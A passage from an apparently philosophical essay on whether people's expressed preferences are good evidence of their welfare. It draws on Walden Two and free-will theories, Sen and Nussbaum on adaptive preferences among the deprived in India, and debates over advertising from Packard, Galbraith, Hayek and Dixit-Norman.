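The same reasoning would apply to everyone if earlier events always settled what people choose. Kane therefore holds that at some points in a person's life, earlier events cannot settle her choice. In these "self-forming actions", she has reasons for two options and could willingly take either. Her choice shapes the will from which she later acts. Burris may have made such a choice when he gave up his university post and walked back to Walden Two. Kane acknowledges that whether the brain contains the right sort of indeterminism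 is an open scientific question that philosophy alone cannot answer.

Most people would probably rather blame the planners than the laws of nature. The philosopher John Martin Fischer sets out Kane's reply in a review, *The Significance of Free Will by Robert Kane* (2000). Kane calls influence like Frazier's "covert nonconstraining control", which works through the target's own wants without her noticing. If a neighbouring village produced the same wants in another child by the same process, but by accident, it would be odd to call that child free and Ruth unfree. Kane concludes that the problem must be determinism itself.

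Fischer agrees that it makes no difference whether someone started the causal chain, but he thinks Kane has overlooked that causes can differ in kind. When a neurosurgeon secretly steers someone's brain, the process behind the choice does not respond suitably to reasons, and it still would not if a freak accident had the same effect. Ordinary deliberation does respond to reasons, and can do so even if earlier events determine every step. Fischer and his co-author Mark Ravizza add that the process must be the person's own.

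Fischer also doesn't think a person must have been able to do otherwise to act freely. He borrows an example from John Locke, in which someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks him in with a person he longs to see. The man wakes up and is glad to stay. He seems to stay freely, although he could not have left. If that is right, a lack of alternatives is not enough to make Ruth unfree.

Fischer believes that the members of Walden Two arguably don't act from processes of their own, and that the processes they do act from may not respond to reasons in the right way. But Ruth would presumably leave if the food ran out or if her child needed a distant hospital, and the self-control she learned from the lollipops probably makes her better at acting on reasons. Still, if nothing she could learn about life elsewhere would seem to her a reason to move away, her wish to stay does not respond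 to reasons, even if nearly everything else about her does.

Fischer's account is more useful than Kane's for learning from Ruth's preferences, because a choice that would have changed if the reasons had been different is evidence about those reasons. An undetermined choice may be her own in a deep sense and still give no evidence about which option is better for her.

### Frankfurt on wanting to want

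Harry Frankfurt offered a way to tell which wants are a person's own without looking into their causes. Holton explains it in *Free Will XII*, his MIT lecture notes. A first-order desire is a desire for something other than a desire, such as a cigarette. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that leads to action.

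Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who crave the same drug equally. One wants not to act on the craving, so when he gives in to it he acts against his own will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. On this account, someone has free will if she has second-order volitions, which are wants about which desires she acts on, and can bring her first-order desires into line with them. The account gives a sensible answer about a smoker who pays a hypnotist to remove his taste for cigarettes. Although the hypnotist changed what he wants, the new desire is his because he wanted the change.

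By the same reasoning, Ruth's wish to stay is hers, because she wants to stay, is glad that she wants to, and acts accordingly. But training can also make her glad. Holton supposes that a hypnotist implants a second-order desire, and that the victim then brings his other desires into line with it. The victim meets Frankfurt's conditions, but he surely isn't free. Requiring higher-order desires doesn't help, since the hypnotist could implant those too.

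Frankfurt later stopped relying on levels of desire and said that a person makes a desire her own by deciding in its favour. He compared this to checking a sum until one is confident that further checks would give the same answer. Holton notes that Frankfurt never analyses what such a decision consists in. Gary Watson proposed instead that people are free when they can bring their desires into line with what they value, but training can shape their values too. Frankfurt accepted that a conditioned desire could be a person's own, because he held that once she identifies with a desire, it doesn't matter how she came to do so.

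On Frankfurt's account, a want is a person's own if the person endorses it, whatever its history. There is a case for disregarding history. Almost anyone's tastes would look suspicious if a critic traced them back far enough, and a rule that let outsiders cancel a want because of its history would give them a great deal of power. But training that makes people's contentment worthless as evidence would still satisfy Frankfurt's account, provided that it also taught them to approve of the wants it produced.

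### Christman and Mele on how a want arose

John Christman and Alfred Mele think a desire's history matters to whether it is a person's own. In "Autonomy and Personal History" (1991), Christman proposed that a desire is a person's own if she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted had she attended to it. Christman also required that nothing inhibited her ability to reflect, and that her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

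This is close to the disclosure test, but it also requires that the person be fit to judge what she learns. A reviewer of Skinner's book in *Partisan Review* (1972) remarks that patients in analysis commonly feel freer when they discover what has been influencing them. Ruth knows how the community trained her and doesn't object, but whether that counts depends on whether the training has also damaged her ability to reflect. Her approval can't show this. An interviewer could ask her what is wrong with Walden Two and why a sensible person might leave. If she had good answers and stayed anyway, her approval would count for much more than if she were merely puzzled, as Mrs Nash was by Castle's question about jealousy.

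Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), imagines two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she came to value hard work through years of reflection. Beth is just as talented but easygoing. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who instill Ann's values in Beth overnight without Beth's knowledge. Beth wakes up eager to work and thoroughly approves of the change. Mele thinks her new values are not as much her own as Ann's are, because the brainwashers bypassed her capacities for controlling her mental life and left her with values she cannot practically shed. On his view, a person's present state of mind is not enough to determine whether her values are her own. The verdict could be different if Beth had arranged the procedure herself.

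Beth's case is persuasive partly because she had values of her own before the brainwashers overrode them. Frazier's staff start with toddlers, who have very little capacity for the training to bypass. A critic who calls the early training of children a kind of brainwashing therefore needs a reason that Mele's example does not supply.

### The member, the child and the swimmer

Two more cases help show where these accounts differ. Tom is ten, and his loving but strict parents praise him when he practises the violin and take away treats when he doesn't. He now wants to practise. Clara is forty and used to hate cold water. She made herself swim in the sea every morning for a winter, hoping to learn to enjoy it, and now she looks forward to it.

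| A want is a person's own if... | Ruth wants to stay | Tom wants to practise | Clara wants to swim | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it goes back to choices that nothing earlier settled (Kane) | No, if training settled it | Probably not yet | Yes, if her decision to start was such a choice | None |
| it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons (Fischer) | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | Reasons |
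| they want to have it (Frankfurt) | Yes | No verdict | Yes | Disclosure, in part |
| they would not have resisted how it arose, on clear reflection (Christman) | Depends on how well she can reflect | Too early to tell | Yes | Disclosure |
| it did not bypass their control over their own mind (Mele) | No clear verdict | No clear verdict | Yes | Reasons and earlier-self |

Clara does well on every account, even though no argument made her enjoy cold water. Her body got used to it, much as the cyclists got used to riding to work for free coffee. Unlike them, she chose the process, knew what it was for and could have stopped. She easily passes the earlier-self test. Her wanting to swim is still not strong evidence that swimming is good for her, because the same determination might have taught her to enjoy something harmful. If she has a weak heart, her doctor's opinion is better evidence than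 her enthusiasm.

Tom's case is much harder. Frankfurt classes children as wantons, although plenty of ten-year-olds want to have different wants, such as wishing they liked practising more. His account therefore doesn't settle Tom's case. Christman could ask Tom to reflect on his upbringing, but a boy who depends on his parents is in a poor position to do that. The earlier-self test doesn't help either, because Tom had no earlier settled views about the violin for his parents to consult.

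None of the accounts gives much support to the removal test, which is a way of gathering evidence rather than a theory of ownership. Mele's account even counts against it. If Ruth moved away and still longed for Walden Two ten years later, she would pass the test, but Mele might see the longing as a sign that she can't get rid of a want that others gave her.

### What separates manipulation from upbringing

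Tom's parents used rewards and penalties to shape his wants before he could judge the result, and Frazier's staff did the same to Ruth. If that makes her want a product of manipulation, his seems to be one too, as would most of what children learn at home. Derk Pereboom developed a similar worry into an argument in *Living Without Free Will* (2001). He describes four versions of Professor Plum, a man who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his thoughts from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, strict training at home and in his community made him selfish. In the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom finds no relevant difference between each version and the next, and concludes that if Plum isn't responsible in the first, he isn't responsible in the last.

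Pereboom was writing about blame, but the same steps lead from Beth's brainwashing to Tom's violin. One response is to follow Frankfurt and ignore how a person came to have their values, so that even Beth's new values are her own as long as she embraces them. Another is to follow Kane and require that some of the choices that formed a person were not determined by anything earlier. That would separate people who have made such choices from people who haven't, but it depends on unsettled facts about the brain, and an observer would have no practical way to check.

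Parents' love makes them more likely to choose something good for their child, but it doesn't help the child tell whether they have. Skinner quotes Rousseau's advice to teachers in *Emile* to let the child believe that he is in control while making sure that he wants only what the teacher wants him to want. Rousseau could recommend this because he trusted teachers to be benevolent, but Skinner observes that benevolence is no guarantee against the misuse of power.

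A better answer compares what different upbringings leave a child able to do. No upbringing can begin by appealing to the child's judgement, because a small child has hardly any, but some upbringings develop that judgement and others stunt it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg made a related argument in 1980, that children have a right to an open future. Tom's parents are doing well by this standard if he can give up the violin for a good reason at twenty, and if they answer him honestly in the meantime when he asks why he has to practise.

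Walden Two gets a mixed result. The self-control it teaches with lollipops would help a member who decided to leave, but Frazier would rather Mrs Nash didn't try to understand the word "jealousy". People without the words for a complaint will find it hard to judge whether they have one, so withholding those words is a worse sign than any of the discomforts that shocked Castle.

This answer gives differences of degree instead of a line between manipulation and upbringing, and it could rank some loving but closed families below Frazier's nursery. Many parents would also deny that they owe their children the ability to question their way of life. Skinner would say that other people value independent judgement so highly because of their culture, just as his own values came from his. That may be true, but an investigator can prefer the testimony of people who judge independently without valuing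 independence for its own sake. If Ruth could have found fault with Walden Two, the fact that she didn't is some evidence of what she wants.

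## Contentment under deprivation

Frazier set out to make people want what Walden Two could provide. Hardship can have a similar effect without anyone intending it, because people often stop wanting what they think they cannot have. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that have shrunk or shifted to fit the options a person believes they have. A government that judges poor people's lives by how satisfied they say they are may then conclude that they need very little.

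### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a starving fox sees ripe red grapes high on a trellis, cannot reach them, and declares that they are too green and fit only for louts. Elster's chapter *Sour grapes* (1983; online edition, 2016) uses the fox to argue against utilitarians who think that society should satisfy people's wants as far as possible. If all the grapes go to other animals, a utilitarian who goes by the fox's preferences will see no loss in leaving him out, because he thinks the grapes are sour. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get any, so the utilitarian is justifying the fox's exclusion with a preference that the exclusion produced.

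The fox's opinion is also no evidence about the grapes. He called them sour because he couldn't reach them, and he would have done so even if they were sweet.

Elster objects to only some of the ways people come to want what they can have. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately try to free themselves from desires they cannot satisfy, which Elster calls character planning. Adaptation, by contrast, happens without the person noticing or choosing it. It also tends to work by devaluing what is out of reach, whereas people who plan their character are more likely to learn to value what is within reach. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if it did not rest on an illusion about the grapes. A Buddhist fox would admit that the grapes were ripe and try to stop wanting them. He would end up just as calm, and he would still answer truthfully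 if asked about the grapes.

Learning can look like adaptation too. Someone who moves from the country to a town may come to prefer the town because she has now tried both. Elster suggests checking whether the change reverses. If she moves back and soon prefers the country again, her preference is probably adapting to wherever she lives. He also rules out adaptation when a person is free to do something else and still wants what she has, because her want then cannot be a response to having no choice. That seems right as long as she knows she is free, since someone who is unaware of her other options may still adapt to having none.

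### The widows and widowers of Singur

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987). He writes that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or resigned to their fate. It then makes sense for them to enjoy small mercies and want only what seems feasible, because this protects them from disappointment. They are as hungry as before, but they will look less deprived on measures of happiness or satisfied desires.

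Sen's best-known example comes from Singur, near Calcutta, where the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health carried out a health survey in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949) published the results in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*. In several works of the 1980s, Sen noted that 48.5% of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of the widows. Sen found this remarkable because widows in India were, if anything, especially likely to go short of food and medical care.

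Nearly all of the difference was in the vaguer category, "indifferent" health, which 45.6% of the widowers and none of the widows reported. Only 2.9% of the widowers and 2.5% of the widows said they were ill. A person needs some idea of how well she ought to feel before she can call her health indifferent. A widow who expected to be tired and hungry might not have thought either worth mentioning.

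The figures have other possible explanations. In household surveys one person often answers for the rest, so some of the widows' answers may have been their sons'. Some widows may have felt unwell but not wanted to complain to a stranger. Men could remarry more easily than women, so those who were still widowers may have been unusually old or sick. A medical examination of the same people would have helped decide between these explanations. Without one, the figures are a striking reason to suspect adaptation but do not establish it.

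Sen also relied on evidence that doesn't depend on people's opinions of their own health. Women tend to outlive men when both get similar food and care, but in the 1980s India had only about 93 women for every 100 men. Sen calculated that India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio had matched the African average. Death counts can also be wrong. After the 1943 famine, a researcher asked people receiving cooked food which of their relatives had died, and found that more men had died than women. But most of the people he asked were women, and a woman's immediate family, not counting herself, usually contains more men than women because it includes her husband. Sen reports that more complete records showed the usual balance of male and female deaths.

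### How contentment can make deprivation worse

Low expectations can also reduce what a person gets. Sen describes a household as a mixture of cooperation and conflict, since its members gain by living together but have to divide the gains. He starts from a bargaining model by the mathematician John Nash, in which two people settle on the division that makes this product as large as possible:

(first person's gain) × (second person's gain)

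Each person's gain is what they get beyond what they would have if cooperation broke down. Suppose a couple has 12 kilos of rice to divide, and neither would get any if they separated. An equal split gives the largest product of their gains, 6 × 6 = 36.

Sen instead lets the bargain depend on how people perceive their interests. Suppose the wife counts a quarter of her husband's rice as a gain of her own, while he counts only what he eats himself. An equal split now gives a product of 7.5 × 6 = 45, but the product rises to 48 if she takes 4 kilos and he takes 8. Her perceived gain is then 4 plus a quarter of 8, or 6. She therefore rates this outcome as highly as a wife who counted only her own rice would rate an equal split, although she has a third less to eat.

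Sen commits only to the direction of the effect, not to a formula like this one. He expects the effect to reinforce itself, because the person who does badly in one round of bargaining gets less schooling and less chance to work outside the home, and so bargains from a weaker position in the next.

### Do deprived people report less illness?

The Singur survey covered one small area, but Sen found a similar pattern when he compared whole states. *Health* (Sen, 2002) points out that Kerala has the highest literacy and longest lives in India, but also by far the highest rate of reported illness. Bihar, where lives are short and schools and clinics are poor, has one of the lowest rates. Americans report even higher rates of the same diseases than Keralans. Sen concludes that people with little education or medical care often fail to recognise their illnesses, and that self-reported illness can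 be "extremely misleading".

Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009), in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, tested this idea by comparing individuals instead of states. If Sen is right, they reasoned, the least educated Indians should report less illness than the most educated, or at least no more. In national surveys from between 1995 and 2004, they reported more. According to the summary in *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017), the odds of reporting any illness were 1.49 times as high for people with no schooling as for those with the most, and the odds of reporting sickness in the previous fifteen days were about 2.5 times as high. Subramanian and colleagues call for a less dismissive view of what people in poor countries say about their health.

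Srinivasan and his co-authors also tested a 2014 national survey and again found that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. Yet they confirm Sen's observation about the states. Over several decades, the poorer states of Bihar, Rajasthan and Uttar Pradesh reported less illness than the national average, while Kerala, West Bengal and Punjab reported more.

Age may be part of the explanation. T. R. Dilip found that people over sixty in Kerala were far more likely than younger adults to report an ailment, and a state where people live longer has more old people. Kerala's high rate may therefore reflect more actual illness as well as more awareness of it. But Dilip also found that within Kerala, people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report illness than those in the lowest. He suggested that being able to reach and afford health services might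 create artificial differences of this kind. This fits Sen's view better than the national results do.

The national results are also more compatible with Sen's argument than they first seem. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people without schooling are ill and half of them notice it, while 10 out of 100 graduates are ill and all of them notice. The unschooled then report 20 cases and the graduates 10. That is twice as much reported illness, as in the surveys, but the unschooled have four times as much illness. Subramanian and colleagues have good evidence that deprivation does not hide enough illness to make the poor look healthier than the rich, but they have not shown that it hides none.

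Researchers need medical tests to check what people report about their health. *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) makes this comparison for hypertension and lung disease, and finds that self-reports substantially understate both. In *Socioeconomic inequalities in non-communicable diseases prevalence in India*, Vellakkal, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) warn that unequal access to healthcare biases self-reported data, since people who never see a doctor have no diagnosis to report. Such under-reporting need not mean that people have adapted to poor health, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and a rich, demanding patient would miss it too.

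Hunger, pain and tiredness would be better conditions to study, because people can feel them and can also get used to them. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. India's early national surveys in the 1950s counted people as ill if they were confined to bed or could not carry on their normal activities. Later surveys counted any departure from physical or mental well-being, which leaves each person to decide what well-being is. Someone who has been exhausted for years may consider that normal and not report it.

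National averages could also miss adaptation in small groups. *Is the “good” self-reported health of Paniya tribes (Wayanad, Kerala, India) misleading?* (Larocque, Mohindra and colleagues, 2007) raises this possibility about the Paniya, who report good health although they are one of the most deprived communities in Kerala.

### Jayamma's silence

Doctors can check a report of good health, but no such test exists for someone's acceptance of her wages. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala for decades. The women did heavier work than the men for less pay, and the employer never promoted them to moulding bricks, which paid better. Jayamma did not protest. She thought this was how things were and would always be.

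Nussbaum uses cases like Jayamma's to attack the view that public decisions should simply add up people's existing preferences, counting them all equally. Nussbaum thinks that if Jayamma has no wish for equal pay, this view gives nobody a reason to change how the kiln pays her. Nussbaum would judge Jayamma's situation by her capabilities, meaning what she is actually able to do and be, such as staying healthy or having some control over her working life.

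The philosopher H. E. Baber replies that people like Jayamma never preferred their condition. Nobody had offered Jayamma equal pay, so she had never turned it down. She may have stayed silent only because she saw no point in complaining. On Baber's account, such people are badly off because they are not living the lives they would choose if they had other options and knew about them. Someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences can therefore condemn the kiln as firmly as Nussbaum does. Baber adds that even people who have come to like bad conditions are typically better off getting what they now like than not getting it, but they are unfortunate because they cannot get something they would like more.

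Baber is probably right about Jayamma. Her silence doesn't show that she wants low wages, just as a full bicycle rack doesn't show that staff love cycling when the company has closed the car park. But another of Nussbaum's examples is harder to explain this way. In a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, she met women who were malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. According to Nussbaum, they had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme brought them together to discuss them. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity.

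Baber could reply that these women would have preferred clean water all along, had they known it was possible. That seems true, but it shifts the argument from their actual preferences to the ones they would have had with more options and better information. An official who visited before the programme could not have inferred those hypothetical preferences from anything the women said. The reply is therefore a good defence of a theory of welfare, but it gives little help to anyone using a survey to find out what people need.

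### Whether adaptation itself is the problem

Elster regards adaptive preferences as a failure of autonomy, because the person's circumstances have shaped the want without her control. Christman and Mele similarly hold that a want's history helps determine whether it is a person's own. The philosopher Serene Khader thinks it is dangerous to describe poor people as lacking autonomy. Once development workers decide that a woman's wishes are not really hers, they have an excuse to ignore her on every subject. They may also misread a sensible decision. A woman who lets her husband eat first may be protecting a marriage she depends on for her own food.

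Khader instead defines inappropriately adaptive preferences in terms of well-being. A preference counts as one if it is inconsistent with the person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change after the person thought it over and experienced better conditions. Khader allows for different cultural ideas of a good life and assumes that people generally want to flourish. She therefore treats an apparently self-destructive preference as a reason to talk to the person and find out what they are trying to achieve.

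Khader's definition would lead to better questions about the woman who eats last, such as whether she would still do so if she had her own income or if there were enough food for everyone. If she would, her habit may be a courtesy that does her no harm. The definition's weakness is that someone still has to say what basic flourishing includes. Food and clean water are easy to include, but outsiders and locals may well disagree about whether a life without paid work or political activity falls short.

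*In defense of adaptive preferences* (Bruckner, 2009) argues that many preferences philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. Almost everyone has trimmed their ambitions to fit their abilities, and a man who loses his hearing and takes up gardening instead of going to concerts is not deceiving himself. Bruckner uses the person's own appraisal of a preference to decide whether it is worth pursuing. The gardener remembers concerts, so he can say what he has lost and why he likes his new life. This test is less reliable for the women in Andhra Pradesh before the programme, who might have approved of their modest wants only because they knew nothing better.

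The philosopher Dale Dorsey goes further and calls adaptive preferences a red herring. Eftekhari (2021) summarises his argument in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, writing that when these preferences are troubling, the reason is always something other than their being adaptive. The women's acceptance of dirty water is bad because the water makes them ill, and it would be just as bad if they had got the preference from a book. Eftekhari replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive mistake in reasoning, such as the fox's move from "I can't reach those grapes" to "those grapes are sour".

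Dorsey is persuasive about what makes a life go badly, since the illness would be equally harmful whatever caused the preference. But adaptation still matters to someone who doesn't know whether the water is harmful and has to rely on what the women say. Their acceptance isn't evidence of the water's quality if they would have accepted it clean or dirty, though it would be useful evidence if they had compared the water with another well's and chosen it. An investigator who can test the water doesn't need to know how the preference arose, but many things people care about can't be tested like this.

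### What happens when new options open

Sen cites studies of women in paid work that bear on the removal test. Zarina Bhatty studied women who made cheap cigarettes in Allahabad and found that most had more money to spend and more say in how to spend it. Many thought they should have a recognised economic role and an income of their own. Maria Mies studied lace makers in Narsapur whose products sold on the world market. They worked at home, supposedly in their spare time, and tended to agree that this was not real work. The contrast suggests that paid work changes how women see themselves mainly when other people recognise it as work. But women who take such jobs may have been more independent to begin with, so the studies cannot show how much the jobs changed them.

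A policy in West Bengal came closer to an experiment, because officials chose at random which villages it would apply to. A 1993 law reserved a third of the leadership posts on India's village councils for women. In *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls* (2012), the economist Lori Beaman and colleagues used 8,453 survey responses from 11- to 15-year-olds and their parents in 495 villages, covering their hopes for the young people's education, marriage and work. They compared villages where the post had never been reserved with villages where it had been reserved for two election cycles.

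Boys generally had higher aspirations than girls. In villages where leadership had been reserved for women for two cycles, the gap was 32% smaller among adolescents and also smaller among their parents. Girls there had caught up with boys in educational attainment and spent less time on household chores. The researchers found no sign that young women's job opportunities had improved, so they concluded that the leaders had mainly served as role models.

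Villages were chosen at random to have women leaders, so the other villages are a good guide to what would have happened without them. Girls in a village run by a woman might have learned to give more ambitious answers, much as the care-home residents told the director they wanted a concert, but politeness explains the schooling results less easily. At least some of the girls' lower aspirations changed when they saw a woman in charge, so those aspirations were not a settled view of what suited them.

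The preference formed under the quota does better on the reasons test than the one it replaced, though the leaders were an influence too and a critic might call both preferences induced. A girl who watches a woman run the village council learns something true about what women can do, and she can decide what to make of it. If she had never seen a woman in office, she would learn only that women in her village don't hold office, and she could easily mistake that for a fact about what they are capable of.

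About two-thirds of the gap in aspirations remained. Some of it may reflect obstacles that a woman on the council could not remove, such as the lack of jobs, or beliefs that would take longer than two election cycles to change. Some girls may also have wanted a life at home even if they had other options. The study cannot separate these explanations, so a modest ambition that persists under a quota is not in itself further proof of deprivation.

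Sen accepts that people may knowingly put other goals before their own well-being. He distinguishes well-being from agency, which includes all the goals a person pursues. A mother who gives her children the best food may understand exactly what she is giving up. Like the well-informed smoker, she is not aiming at her own good. A nutritionist's finding that she is underweight would not show that she is wrong about what she wants.

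Suppose 100 women in a village say they don't want paid work. Seventy say so because they think nobody would hire them, and thirty mean it. An official who believes them all leaves the seventy without jobs they would want, while one who makes paid work compulsory overrules the thirty. If the official arranges real jobs and lets the women choose, most of the seventy can take one and the thirty can stay at home. Some women may still refuse because their husbands object or because they have had no chance to try the work, so the offer may need to include protection and a trial period. But a woman who has tried the job, could safely keep it and still prefers to stay at home has given much better evidence of what she wants than she could have given before. The fact that her preference once fitted her circumstances is then not a good enough reason to overrule her.

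## Advertising and the manufacture of demand

People can learn from hardship to want less than would be good for them. In the 1950s, critics of rich countries worried instead that companies with more to sell than people seemed to need were using advertising to teach people to want more. If the advertising worked, high sales would be poor evidence that the goods made anyone better off.

### From Huxley to Marcuse

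Aldous Huxley had already imagined an economy like this in *Brave New World* (1932). Frazier trains people to be happy with what a small community can supply, but the rulers of Huxley's World State need people to buy what its factories make. They condition the masses to hate the countryside, because a love of nature creates no demand for manufactured goods, and to love country sports, which require a train ride and elaborate equipment. Recordings played to sleeping children repeat that "ending is better than mending", so that they will replace old clothes instead of repairing them.

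In *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), Huxley argued that commercial advertisers had found a milder method. They look for a common wish or fear and use words and pictures to connect it with a product, so a woman who buys face cream is paying for the hope of being beautiful. Such an advertisement does badly on the reasons test, because it would sell a useless cream as easily as a good one.

In *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), the journalist Vance Packard described how advertisers hired psychologists to conduct long interviews and look for motives that buyers did not recognise in themselves. The best known of these psychologists, Ernest Dichter, promised companies that he could mobilise and manipulate needs their customers already had. This suggests that he attached existing wants to new products rather than creating new ones. A man who buys a large car to feel powerful probably wanted to feel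 powerful before he saw the advertisement. The advertiser induced his preference for the car as a means to that feeling, and after a few months the buyer can find out whether it works.

Packard's informants earned their living by selling persuasion, so they had a motive to exaggerate, and one of them, the market researcher James Vicary, made up a study. In September 1957, he told a press conference that he had flashed the messages "Eat Popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" on a cinema screen in Fort Lee, New Jersey, each for 1/3,000 of a second. He said that 45,699 people had been exposed to them, and that popcorn sales had risen by 57.5% and Coca-Cola sales by 18.1%. Huxley devoted a chapter to subliminal persuasion the following year. But Vicary could not reproduce the result, and the cinema's manager later said that no such test had taken place. In 1962, Vicary admitted that the study was a gimmick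 he had invented to attract advertisers as clients for his failing business.

The philosopher Herbert Marcuse made a broader charge that did not depend on any secret technique. In *One-Dimensional Man* (1964), he defined false needs as those that powerful interests impose on people to keep them working and obedient. He counted most desires to relax, have fun and consume as advertisements suggest among them. People may enjoy satisfying such needs, but Marcuse called the result "euphoria in unhappiness".

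Marcuse thought that individuals must decide for themselves which of their needs are false and that no tribunal could rightly decide for them. But he also thought their answers are not their own while they are being manipulated, which means nobody can answer now. He has good reason to distrust contented shoppers, but because he could attribute any answer they gave to manipulation, his theory gives no way to discover that a particular need is genuine.

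### Galbraith's dependence effect

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958), in *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of his book *The Affluent Society*, gave the worry a form that is easier to examine. His target was the belief that rich countries urgently need to produce more. The argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Producing more is urgent only if the wants it would satisfy are urgent.
2. A want is urgent only if it originates with the person who has it.
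3. As a society grows richer, production increasingly creates the wants that it then satisfies.
4. Wants created in this way do not originate with the people who have them.
5. Satisfying these wants therefore cannot justify the production.

Galbraith supports step 3 by describing a passive and an active way for production to create wants. When one family buys a new car, its neighbours begin to want one too. Companies also create wants deliberately through advertising. Americans spent about $110 billion on advertising in 1987, though he grants that not all of it went on creating wants. He adds that a hungry man needs no advertisement to tell him about food, so a want that advertising can create is not very urgent.

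Galbraith thinks even strange wants can be worth satisfying. In his example, if demons attacked a man every morning and gave him a passion for silk shirts or chamber pots, it would be right to help him find some. But if the man has been raising the demons himself, and trying to satisfy his passion stirs them up further, he might do better to have fewer demons than to get more shirts.

Another of his comparisons shows the limits of the argument. A humanitarian keeps collecting money for hospital beds and refuses to notice that the town doctor is running over pedestrians to keep the beds full. The injured pedestrians do need the beds. In the same way, a man whom advertising has made miserable about his old car may feel better in a new one. But the full beds are not evidence that the hospital has made the town healthier.

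Galbraith concludes only that we can no longer assume people are better off when production is higher, since they may be just as well off as before. Suppose a family wants ten things and owns eight. If it buys the other two while advertisements add two new wants, it still lacks two things it wants.

### Hayek's reply

The economist Friedrich Hayek attacked step 2 in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He agreed that people would not want most things if they did not live among others who made and used them. Probably only the wants for food, shelter and sex are innate, and people learn the rest. But he argued that if learned wants were unimportant, nearly everything in human culture would be unimportant too. Nobody longed for novels before there were novels, and Hayek said his own taste for Jane Austen and Anthony Trollope did not originate with him. Schools deliberately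 give children a taste for literature and even employ writers to do it. He asked whether this is reprehensible or proves that poetry is worthless to the pupils who come to love it.

This reply, which resembles the objection that an ordinary upbringing also gives children wants they did not choose, refutes step 2. But a better version of step 2 would ask whether people would have been less likely to want the thing if it had been worse. The taste for Austen passes this test, because teachers assign dozens of authors and pupils forget most of them but keep rereading a few, so the rereading is evidence of the books' quality. If the romance in an advertisement would sell any face cream, good or bad, then the sales are not evidence of the cream's quality. On this version, Galbraith's conclusion holds for only some products, and only research can show how many.

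Hayek also thought that Galbraith had blurred the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Every producer tries to make people want its goods, but other producers and the buyer's neighbours also influence the buyer, so no single producer can determine what a particular person will want. He conceded that if producers could deliberately determine what people want, Galbraith's conclusions would have some validity.

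Competition is a good safeguard when people choose between rival brands, but a weaker one against claims that all the rivals make. Ten makers of face cream disagree about which cream is best, but they all say that a face needs cream. A woman who tries several and settles on one gives some evidence that it is better than the others, but much less evidence that she is better off using cream at all. Face cream also competes with books and holidays, as Hayek could answer, but few companies profit from persuading people to work shorter hours and buy less of everything, and that alternative matters most for Galbraith's claim about total production.

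Hayek is more convincing about policy. Galbraith wanted rich countries to spend more on public services because he thought their important private needs were already met. Hayek recalls Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. Their spending may have been foolish, but it did not show that they had more money than they needed. Even if advertising persuades people to waste part of their income, they may still have important needs that a higher income would meet.

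### Judging advertising by tastes before or after

Suppose an advertisement raises the most that someone would pay for a bottle of shampoo from $4 to $5. An economist who measures benefits by what people are willing to pay has to decide whether the bottle is worth $4 or $5 to the buyer.

In the textbook chapter *Advertising and Welfare*, Tremblay and Tremblay (2012) argue that whether to judge an advertisement by a consumer's earlier or later tastes depends on what the advertisement did. Her earlier tastes are the better guide if it only persuaded her, and her later tastes are better if it told her something true and useful. For example, eating broccoli benefits her health whether or not she knows it, so an advertisement that informs her of the benefits brings her valuation of broccoli closer to the truth. This distinction is sensible, but many advertisements inform and persuade at once.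 Bagwell (2003) surveys decades of research in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* and finds that no single view of how advertising works fits every market.

Dixit and Norman (1978), in an article also called *Advertising and Welfare*, looked for results that hold whichever tastes one uses. Suppose that a company with no competitors sells 1,000 bottles of shampoo a week. A small advertising campaign lets it charge 5 cents more and sell a few extra bottles, and its weekly profit rises by $30 after it has paid for the campaign. But regular customers are now paying $50 more (1,000 × 5 cents) for shampoo they were already buying. That money only moves from them to the company, so it has to come off:

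change in welfare ≈ change in profit − (bottles sold before × rise in price)

Here the change is 30 − 50, a loss of $20 a week. The result is nearly the same whether we use the old tastes or the new ones, because only the value of the few extra bottles differs. Those bottles are worth slightly less than their price by the old tastes and slightly more by the new ones, and the difference is negligible when the campaign is small.

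A company that maximizes profit will advertise until one more advertisement adds nothing to its profit. At that point the first term in the formula is zero and only the loss remains, so people as a whole would gain if the company advertised a little less. Dixit and Norman concluded that such advertising is excessive even when judged by the tastes it has created, and even when the company's profits count as a benefit.

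This cleverly avoids the problem, but it depends on advertising raising the price. Bagwell reports mixed evidence on whether it does, and advertisements that tell people where to find the cheapest shampoo may well lower the price.

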